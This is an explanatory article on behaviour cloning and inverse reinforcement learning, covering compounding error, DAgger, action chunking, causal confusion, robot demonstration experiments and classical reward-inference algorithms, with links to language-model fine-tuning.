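# Inverse reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning: learning rewards and policies from expert behaviour

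## What can be learned from watching an expert?

Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning are two ways of training a machine from records of an expert at work. In behaviour cloning, a program learns to predict the expert's action in each situation and then takes that action itself. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program uses the expert's actions to infer a reward function, a rule for scoring steps or outcomes, under which those actions would make sense. It then looks for behaviour that scores well. Engineers have applied both methods to robots and cars. Developers use methods closely related to both to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn partly from example answers written by people.

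A demonstration is a record of an expert doing the task. For a robot or a car, it is a sequence of situations and actions; for a language model, it is a prompt and a written answer. Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning can use the same demonstrations, but they need different assumptions. Behaviour cloning predicts what a person will do next, and regularities in what the person did before may be enough for that. Inferring what the person values, as inverse reinforcement learning does, also requires an assumption about how values lead to actions, and people do not always act on their values, or act on them well.

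### Decisions in sequence

The framework common to both methods is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice under uncertainty. It has these parts:

- The state s describes the situation at one moment. It must hold everything about the past that bears on what comes next, which is the meaning of "Markov" here.
- The action a is one of the options open in that state.
- The transition dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′.
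- The reward function r(s, a) scores the step.
- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts beside an immediate one.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over an episode, that is, one run of the task from start to finish:

G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Solving a Markov decision process means finding a policy with the highest expected return. A policy's regret is how far its expected return falls below that maximum. Some papers measure regret against the expert instead, which can make a mediocre policy look good if the expert is mediocre too.

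When the reward function is available, reinforcement learning can find a good policy by trial and error. The learner tries actions, observes the rewards, and shifts probability towards actions that led to high returns. It has to keep trying some actions that look inferior, in case it has misjudged them. Chess suits the method well because a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite chess programs that surpassed the best human players by learning from this reward in games against themselves. They also repeat two examples from Paul Christiano and colleagues of tasks with no such obvious score, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Anyone can recognise a clean table, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards cleaning and nothing else. Demonstrations are attractive in cases like these because a person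 can show the task without defining it.

### A driver with three routes

Suppose a driver makes the same commute every morning and takes route A on 70% of days, route B on 20% and route C on 10%. Each morning is a very short decision process. The state is the driver at home, the actions are the three routes, and the episode ends on arrival.

A behaviour cloner fits a policy to these records by making the recorded actions as probable as it can. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the general objective, which is to maximise the average of log π(a | s) over the expert's state–action pairs. Here that average is

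0.7 log p(A) + 0.2 log p(B) + 0.1 log p(C),

and it is largest when the three probabilities are exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The cloner reproduces the percentages. It needs no map, no travel times and no idea of why anyone would take route C. (On tasks with many steps there is a catch, because a small error can carry the cloner into states that the expert never visited.)

An inverse learner treats the same percentages as evidence about what the driver values. Perhaps A is fastest, B avoids a toll and C runs along the river. In an ordinary Markov decision process, each state has one best action unless several tie, so a driver who always maximised the return would take the same route every day. The learner therefore needs some way to account for the other 30% of mornings, when the driver takes a different route.

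Rawat and Rust describe two standard explanations for the variation. Economists usually assume that the driver knows something the observer does not, such as that morning's traffic report, so each choice is the best one that day and only looks random to the observer. Much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning instead makes the policy itself random, by giving the decision maker a bonus for spreading its choices over several actions. Under the usual assumptions, both explanations lead to the same formula for the choice probabilities, so we cannot tell which is right from the 70, 20 and 10 alone. An early Bayesian method from 2007 treats the variation as error, meaning that the driver chose badly on some mornings. Which explanation is true hardly matters for predicting tomorrow's route, but it matters a good deal for a machine that will act on the driver's behalf, because the machine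 should respect a preference for the river but correct a wrong turn.

### Why want the reward?

Copying an expert is much simpler than inferring the expert's reward function, so inferring rewards is worthwhile only if it provides something copying cannot. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had two uses in mind: learning a skill from an expert, and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. For the first, they argued that the reward is often a much shorter description of the behaviour than the policy is. For the second, a copy of the behaviour is not enough, because it does not show what the system is optimising.

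In chess, for example, the reward can be stated in one sentence, while a policy must specify a move for every position, and Sun and van der Schaar put the number of states in board games at around 10 to the power of 100. Because the reward is shorter to describe, learning it should take less data than learning the policy. This holds only for tasks with a simple reward, and nobody has shown that good conversation has one.

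Ng and Russell also held that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The claim about transfer is easiest to see when something changes, such as roadworks closing route A. The cloner has no record of such a morning. It could divide the A days between B and C in the old ratio of two to one, but it would have no evidence that the driver would choose that way. An inverse learner that had correctly inferred how the driver trades minutes against tolls could work out the better of B and C, and could also assess a route D that opened last week.

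That depends heavily on inferring the reward correctly. An inferred reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly in one setting and still mislead in another, because it reflects the roads as well as the driver. Rawat and Rust give the example of an automated car whose designers infer its reward from city traffic. The car may drive well in the city but fail in the country, where traffic follows different dynamics, and the inferred reward would then have the same weakness as the cloned policy.

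A third reason is that a learner with the right reward might do better than the expert. Suppose the driver cares only about time, and that A takes 30 minutes, B 35 and C 45. The driver then averages 32.5 minutes. The best policy is to take A every day, so the driver's regret is 2.5 minutes a day. A perfect clone has zero regret relative to the driver, but it has the same regret of 2.5 minutes a day relative to the best policy. A learner that inferred that less time is better, and optimised for that, would take A every day and arrive in 30 minutes.

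This argument is hard to reconcile with the original definition of the problem. If the method assumes that the expert is optimal, the learner cannot do better, so it needs some account of how the expert falls short. Sun and van der Schaar, following 2019 work by Daniel Brown and colleagues, connect better-than-expert performance with people's judgements about which of two attempts is better, rather than with demonstrations alone. Any improvement also depends on how well the inferred reward captures what the expert wants. If the driver takes C once a fortnight to visit a parent, a policy of always taking A saves 2.5 minutes, but the driver misses the visit.

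However, some purposes don't require the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward function but produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by that unknown reward. This is enough for an engineer who wants to build a competent driver, but not for someone who wants to know what the expert values.

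### Economists had the problem first

Economists were inferring preferences from choices well before machine learning. In Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, from the 1930s and 1940s, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. If the same shopper later buys the second basket when both are again affordable, no single fixed ranking can explain the purchases. The theory therefore offers a way to test whether choices are consistent with any stable goal before trying to identify the goal. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) brings this approach to machine learning. The method first checks whether a decision maker's choices across several environments are consistent with optimal behaviour, and only then computes a set of costs that could explain them, rather than a single estimate.

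Samuelson's shopper makes separate purchases, but many choices affect later ones. Economists developed dynamic discrete choice models to study such choices. Daniel McFadden had shown how to model one-off choices statistically in 1973, and in 1987 John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, extended this approach to sequences of choices. Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin. The teaching page *Rust (1987) Part 1* explains that each month, for each bus, Zurcher could either keep the engine and do routine maintenance or pay a large one-time cost to replace it. Waiting saved money that month but left an older engine for the next. Rust used the record of these decisions to estimate the payoffs that Zurcher was most likely maximising.

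Economists' case for estimating payoffs is another form of the argument from transfer, which Rawat and Rust illustrate with Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what Danish households want from cars, then simulated their behaviour under other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only summarised past purchases could not have produced that comparison, but its accuracy depends on assumptions about preferences that the purchases alone cannot confirm.

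Control engineers came to a similar question separately when Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 under what conditions a given control system is optimal for some cost. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, stated the problem for machine learning as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment, including its own body. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Russell had already observed that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out one reward. Ng and Russell met the same difficulty in 2000 and chose, among the many rewards that fit, one that separates the expert's policy as widely as possible from alternative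 policies.

### Text as a decision process

A language model is a policy in the sense defined above because it writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In an example from Sun and van der Schaar, the state is the text "The color of the sky". The model picks the token "is", which is added to the text to form the new state. It then picks "blue", which completes the sentence. At each step, the model chooses among roughly 32,000 to 128,000 possible tokens, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

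| Part | The driver | The language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | At home, about to leave | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | Route A, B or C | The next token |
| Dynamics | Roads and traffic, partly known | Add the token to the text, known exactly |
| Policy | 70%, 20%, 10% | A probability for every token |
| Reward | Unknown | Usually one score at the end of the answer |

Text generation differs from driving in its dynamics. Adding a token to a text involves no chance, so, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, all the randomness lies in the policy. A developer can let the model write thousands of answers and see exactly where its choices lead, whereas each real trial with a car takes time and may hurt someone. This is true only within a single answer. Once a user replies or a search engine returns a page, the next state depends on something outside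 the model.

Researchers also choose how finely to divide the task. *CPGD* (2025) distinguishes a token-level process, where every token is an action, from a response-level one, where the whole answer is a single action. (In the commute example, each turn at a junction could likewise be an action, instead of each route.) *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (November 2026) still uses the token-level version, with a reward that arrives only when the answer ends. *Hista and Numca* (2026) does the same and sets the discount factor to 1. Sun and van der Schaar remark that this setting makes a correct answer of 300,000 tokens worth as much as one of 300, while a lower factor favours shorter answers.

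Text does not supply a reward. For some tasks, a program called a verifier can provide one by checking whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. No such program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful, so for tasks like this the developer has the same two options as in the driving example. One is to train the model to predict example answers, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning and which is behaviour cloning applied to text. The other is to infer a reward from what people write or prefer, and then train the model against it.

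Training against a reward usually comes with a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from a starting policy. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two statisticians who defined the measure.) The learner maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π / π₀) over the actions that the new policy takes. If the driver's percentages are the starting policy, always taking route A has a KL of log(1/0.7), about 0.36, and always taking C has one of log(1/0.1), about 2.30. A switch to C would thus need a much larger gain in reward to be worthwhile. Developers want this brake because a learned reward is only an estimate, and it is least reliable for behaviour unlike any in the data behind it.

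## How does behaviour cloning work, and when do its mistakes build up?

Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with the right answers. Here each example is a state from a demonstration, and the answer is the action the expert took there. With n demonstrations of H steps each, the usual objective is to find the policy π that minimises

Σ −log π(a | s),

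where the sum runs over all n × H pairs. Each term is the log loss for one step. If the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. At 0.7 it is 0.36, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. This is the commuter's objective from the previous section with the sign reversed. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, engineers often minimise the squared difference between the predicted and the actual action. That amounts to log loss for a policy whose actions follow a bell curve of fixed width.

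The objective doesn't include rewards or the consequences of actions, so the engineer needs no simulator or trial and error and can reuse any software built for supervised learning. However, supervised learning assumes that new examples will resemble the training examples. Cloning breaks this assumption because a cloned driver's mistake changes what the driver sees next, unlike a spam filter's mistake, which has no effect on the next email.

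### Leaving the expert's path

Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN (1988) was a neural network that learned to drive a van from recordings of human driving. A human driver never strays far from the path, so the recordings contained no examples of how to get back to it. If the network drifted towards the edge of the road, it had to steer from images unlike any in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch between the training states and the states the learner reaches "distribution shift". It leads to compounding error, in which one error makes the next more likely.

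Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and that the cloner disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The argument has three steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the cloner sees the states the expert would have seen, and incurs the same costs.
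2. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is at most Hε.
3. After a mistake, the worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The extra cost at any step is therefore at most Hε, and over H steps it is at most H²ε.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the length.

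A cloner with a 1% error rate at each step drives for 100 steps. On a mountain road with a sheer drop, any mistake puts the car off the road for good. The chance of still being on the road after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, so the expected number of steps off the road is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ over the 100 steps, or about 37. The bound gives 100 because it adds up the chances of mistakes as if they never overlapped. If the road has a wide shoulder and the cloner corrects every mistake at the next step, each mistake puts the car off the road for one step, and the expected total is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

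The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, the expected loss on the mountain road is about 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the distance nearly quadruples the loss.

### Asking the expert again

The good outcome on the wide road depends on the cloner knowing how to steer from the shoulder, where the expert never drove. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to teach the learner what to do in such states. It starts with ordinary cloning. The learner then drives, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the program adds these labelled states to the data and trains again. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

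How much this helps depends on the recoverability parameter, u, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On the road with a shoulder, u is 1, and on the mountain road it can be as large as H. Ross and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is at most about uHε, where ε now measures errors on states that the learner visits. When u is small, this bound grows in proportion to the length of the task. When one mistake is fatal, u is about H and the bound is quadratic again, because advice about recovery can't help after a fall.

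In one test of DAgger, a simple linear controller used small, coarse images to steer around a floating track in the racing game Super Tux Kart, and a person supplied the correct steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more demonstration laps, because the laps were similar and rarely showed the driver recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Once DAgger's training data included these stuck positions, its player travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 or so.

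The method requires an expert who stays available and can say what to do in situations that someone else has created. This is easy when the expert is a program, as it was for Mario, and harder when the expert is a surgeon or a driver.

### How many demonstrations does a long task need?

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain assumptions, cloning alone does much better than the bound suggests. They asked how many demonstrations the learner needs, instead of taking its error rate as given.

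Their main assumption is realisability, which means that the set of policies the learner can choose from, Π, includes the expert's own. For simplicity they take Π to be finite, and they write R for the largest total reward an episode can bring. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cloner's regret against the expert is at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The length of the task, H, does not appear explicitly, but it can still have an effect through R, which equals H if every step can earn up to 1 (the "dense" case), or through the size of Π. In many cases, log |Π| does not grow with H when policies apply the same rule at every step or share parameters across steps, as a language model does, but it does grow when policies have a separate rule for each step.

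The proof uses the probability ρ that the cloner departs from the expert at least once in an episode. Such an episode can lose at most R, so the regret is at most Rρ. ρ is the same whether the expert or the cloner is in control, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. Minimising log loss on the expert's episodes therefore makes ρ shrink in proportion to 1/n on the cloner's episodes too.

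The figure of 37 steps still holds. A cloner that errs on 1% of steps departs from the expert in 63% of 100-step episodes, and on the mountain road its performance suffers as a result. The analysis changes the number of demonstrations needed to avoid such a cloner. The older argument multiplied two worst cases, one for learning from n demonstrations and one for the damage done by each error, but under these assumptions the two do not occur together.

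The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed regret grows with the number of steps, according to Foster and colleagues' bounds.

| Expert and policy | Total reward capped | Up to 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | No growth | H |
| Deterministic expert, separate rule for each step | H | H² |
| Stochastic expert, shared parameters | No growth | H² |

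A stochastic expert, who may act differently in the same state, is harder to copy. The regret then falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed again grows in proportion to H², but this drops to H if no single action can change the expected outcome much, for better or worse. People who write example answers for language models are stochastic experts, since two good answers to the same prompt seldom match word for word.

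The paper also proves that, if the learner can represent the expert (a condition called realisability), no interactive method beats cloning across all sets of policies. DAgger can still help when each step has its own rule, or when the expert's early behaviour is hard to imitate but its corrections are easy to learn. Realisability also matters a great deal in practice, because the network may be unable to represent a person's policy.

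Their experiments satisfied that assumption because the expert was a neural network and the cloner had the same architecture. They also normalised the rewards, so they tested only the "no growth" column. In Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, regret stayed roughly level as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game Beamrider it fell slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more data. In the text experiment, however, a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and its regret rose with length. They attribute this to the task becoming more complex and requiring a more complicated expert policy, and they found that the norms of the expert network's weights did grow with length. That is consistent with the theory, but it also means that parameter sharing alone does not guarantee that long texts are as easy to imitate as short ones.

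Later theory has mostly studied less favourable cases. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a 2020 result that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case for policies stored as a table, even when the learner can query the expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that when expert feedback is noisy, there is a task with only three actions and two candidate policies in which any learner needs data proportional to H, even if it knows how the noise behaves and can query the expert throughout.

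### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument depends on the cloner matching the expert exactly for most of an episode. The cloner can do this when the actions are tokens or button presses, but a steering angle is a real number, so a prediction that is off by a millionth of a degree still counts as a disagreement. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a simple class of smooth functions that a learner can estimate to within 1/n from n examples while still having an exact-match error rate of 100%. Then ρ is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

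Errors can build up even in stable systems, where the effect of a small nudge dies away exponentially both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. For some tasks in such systems, every smooth, deterministic cloner provably has an error in use that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power of H, where H is the number of steps, until the error reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05 to the power of H is about 130.

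The trouble comes from a cloner that reacts to its own errors without knowing how the system will respond. In a simplified version from the paper, the learner's deviation x from the expert's path changes at each step according to

x′ = ±ρx + u,

where u is now the control action, ρ is now a fixed number greater than 1, and the learner does not know whether the sign is plus or minus. Suppose ρ is 1.1 and the cloner applies u = −1.1x. If the sign is plus, the deviation vanishes at once. If it is minus, the deviation is multiplied by −2.2 at every step, and a deviation of 0.001 passes 2 within ten steps. Every smooth policy has this problem for one of the two signs. The expert's data cannot settle which sign is right, because the expert never deviates. (This simplified system is unstable when left alone. The full proof uses two-dimensional systems that are stable.)

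The result covers any method, including inverse reinforcement learning, that learns from the expert's data without interacting with the environment. If the system is unstable when left alone, there are tasks on which every such method fails, whatever kind of policy it produces. However, cloning does work if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path to show how the expert corrects deviations.

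In simulations of their hard case, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a cloner's error on held-out demonstrations kept falling during training while its performance when run got worse. Random actions did better than any of the trained policies, because the system settled down when actions did not depend on its state. These simulations were designed as worst cases. Foster and colleagues found that error did not grow with episode length in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, so an engineer cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular robot's mistakes will build up.

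One possible remedy is to round continuous actions to a finite set, so that the learner can again match the expert's actions exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this approach and looks for ways to control the error.

### Why robots predict several actions at once

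Most modern robot policies use action chunking. The policy predicts the next k actions from one camera image, carries out some or all of them without using a new image, and then predicts another batch. Two methods from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, made this standard.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual explanation, that a robot that makes fewer decisions has fewer opportunities to compound its errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give a more specific account in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the system is stable when left alone, deviations shrink while the robot carries out a chunk, because the policy is not reacting to them. Long enough chunks therefore prevent errors from growing exponentially. Many robot arms are stable in this way because the policy only chooses target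 positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them.

When the system is not stable by itself, chunking is not enough and the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues show that adding random noise to some of the expert's actions during the demonstrations is enough. The recordings then include recoveries from small deviations. DAgger collects the same kind of data, but it requires training a policy first and bringing the expert back to correct it.

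It is less clear whether this is why chunking helps in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but uses an image from several steps earlier. The delayed policy did as well as chunking or better. The demonstrators' actions were also easiest to predict from what they had seen ten steps earlier, which suggests that human demonstrators do not respond only to the present moment.

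Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but on these tasks a delay was enough to do so. They found that chunking also helps in some settings because a policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from images of many different ages, and so behaves like an ensemble of policies. They matched chunking's performance in both simulated and real tasks by choosing the delay at random at each step.

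### Right action, wrong reason

A cloner can also make mistakes even when it predicts the expert's actions very well, because it may have learned the wrong rule. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). The expert acts on some features of the situation while others merely accompany the action, and the demonstrations don't show which are which. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and will then fail if someone moves the bowl.

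The most troublesome correlate is often the expert's own previous action. If an expert's car waits at a red light for 299 frames of video and moves off in the next, a policy that repeats its last action is right in 299 of the 300 frames but never leaves the light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Because of it, giving a cloned policy more information, such as the car's speed or recent history, can make the policy worse. More demonstrations of the same kind may not help much, since the shortcut predicts almost all of their actions correctly.

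*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises a two-stage remedy that De Haan and colleagues proposed. The learner first trains policies for many different guesses about which features cause the expert's actions, then runs targeted tests to find out which guess is right. De Haan and colleagues saw the problem in natural imitation tasks but had tried their solution only in simpler, synthetic ones. The method in the 2020 copycat paper needs no such tests, but only because it assumes that the previous action is the source of the problem.

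Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that one earlier work blamed distribution shift caused by feedback and denied that causal confusion was involved. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the shortcut becomes apparent only once the learner's own actions supply the history. The 2026 paper argues that each known case has needed its own fix, and that the general remedy, asking the expert again as in DAgger, takes a lot of resources.

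### From 12 to 200 demonstrations

Theory predicts how the need for data grows, but not how many demonstrations a real task takes. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured this on a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. He trained four policies on the same sets of demonstrations and scored 1,340 attempts. ACT and Diffusion Policy were trained from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 had been pretrained on data from other robots. The table gives success rates for the version of each policy that worked.

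| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 25 | 28% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 45% | 68% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 75% | 35% | 20% |
| 200 | 88% | 73% | 38% | 40% |

Earlier training gave π0.5 a large advantage with 12 or 25 demonstrations and no measurable advantage with 100 or more. More demonstrations also changed how ACT failed. With 12, its gripper usually closed in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but sometimes lost its grip, and with 100 or more it rarely made either mistake.

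The results at the right-hand end of the table should be read with caution because Cowling kept the length of training fixed. Each demonstration was therefore used about 17 times less often when there were 200 than when there were 12. The flat results for π0.5 could mean that it had reached its limit or that it needed longer training. Each figure comes from 20 to 50 attempts at one task, so differences of less than about 25 percentage points could be chance. For π0.5, which weights were trained mattered more than the number of demonstrations. A method that adjusts only 0.07% of the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts, compared with 130 of 200 for the version in the table.

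In the oddest failure, the arm never moved. Each demonstration began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator started. Trained on these recordings, Diffusion Policy failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. When Cowling cut out the pauses, it failed to start in 15 of 150. The policy had probably learned to stay in the starting position, as the operator had done for dozens of frames at a time.

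Chunk length may be part of the reason. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, which also froze often, predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, so at the start of a typical demonstration every action they had to predict was to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, long enough to include the first movement, and it never froze. But π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze either, so chunk length cannot be the whole explanation.

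Such differences barely show up in prediction error. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports how well policies of the same types predicted actions in demonstrations they had not seen. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 12 to 200 cut the error by 40% for ACT and by 39% for Diffusion Policy with the pauses left in. In Cowling's trials, the same increase raised ACT's successes from 1 in 40 attempts to 35 in 40, but those of Diffusion Policy, with the pauses left in, only from 0 in 20 to 2 in 20.

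## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn behaviour into a reward?

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a reward function for which the best policy would reproduce the expert's behaviour. Many reward functions usually qualify, and the classical algorithms, published between 2000 and 2008, differ mainly in how they choose among them.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

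In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with the easiest case. The learner knows the dynamics and the expert's action in every state, the expert is optimal, and the reward depends only on the state. Let R be the vector of rewards, one per state, with the actions relabelled so that the expert always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action. The vector V of state values, which are the expected returns from each state, satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

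The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. For every state s and every other action a, this means

(P₁(s) − Pₐ(s)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0,

where P₁(s) and Pₐ(s) are the probabilities of each next state after action 1 and after action a. The left-hand side is the expected value of the next state if the expert acts as usual, minus the expected value if the expert takes action a once and then returns to the usual policy.

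Suppose a cat can sit on a chair by the window or one by the door, can switch at every step, and always chooses the window. The inequalities then reduce to R(window) ≥ R(door), whatever the discount factor. The cat's behaviour shows that the window chair is at least as rewarding as the door chair, but not how much the rewards differ.

The inequality is not strict, so a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it makes every policy optimal. Any other constant reward also makes every policy optimal.

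Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards that separate the expert's action clearly from the alternatives. In each state, they took the gap between the expert's action and the next best one, and they chose R to maximise

(sum of the gaps over all states) − λ × (sum of |R(s)| over all states),

subject to the inequalities and to a limit, |R(s)| ≤ R_max. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, explains the two additions. Without the limit, doubling every reward would double every gap, so there would be no maximum. The penalty λ favours rewards that are zero in most states. The result is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

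For the cat, with R_max = 1 and λ below 2, the program gives the window a reward of 1 and the door −1. With λ above 2, it gives both zero. The size of the rewards therefore depends on settings the engineer picked. The preference for wide gaps is also a heuristic, as Ng and Russell acknowledged, and it will mislead the learner if the expert was really choosing between options of nearly equal value.

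The recovered reward also depends on the environment's dynamics. If the learner has only estimated them, a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal in the estimated environment may not make it optimal in the real one. Komanduru and Honorio proved that a variant of the linear program avoids this with on the order of n² log(nk) / β² samples, for n states and k actions. β measures how far some reward can separate the expert's policy from the alternatives. The number of samples grows without limit as β approaches zero.

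Researchers still use these constraints, sometimes without first choosing a single reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward that fits. They also allow several imperfect demonstrators, as long as someone can bound how far each falls short of the best policy. Each demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of rewards can shrink but never grow. Constant rewards stay in the set however many demonstrators there are, so a machine that has to act still needs a rule for choosing a reward.

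### Matching the expert without finding the reward

The basic linear program needs the expert's action in every state, but a real learner usually sees a few episodes. Ng and Russell did propose a version for sampled episodes, which Parr describes as an important first step but not very practical. Abbeel and Ng made the problem smaller by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

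R(s) = w · φ(s).

For a car, the features φ might record whether it has just hit something and which lane it is in. The weights w set the trade-offs between these features. Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could drive competently but could not have written those weights down.

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average over an episode. Since the reward is linear in the features, the policy's expected return is simply w · μ(π). Now suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. For any weights of length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

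|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The true weights are among those covered once we scale them to length 1 or less. So whatever the true reward is, the learner's return under it is within ε of the expert's.

The commuter with three routes shows the strength and limits of this result. Routes A, B and C take 30, 35 and 45 minutes, and the expert averages 32.5 minutes, the only feature in this example. A commuter who alternates between A and B has the same average, as does one who takes A five days out of six and C on the sixth. If the expert's reward depends only on minutes and changes by a fixed amount with each one, all three do equally well, whether the expert hates or enjoys each minute. But if the expert also likes the river along route C, the commuter who alternates between A and B misses it. Abbeel and Ng showed that the loss from an incomplete list of features is at most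 proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features leave out.

Their algorithm finds a matching policy in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

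The loop always ends, and the learner can then match the expert by picking one of the listed policies at random, with suitable probabilities, at the start of each episode. The number of demonstrations the proof requires grows with the number of features, not the number of states. On a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, the method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions.

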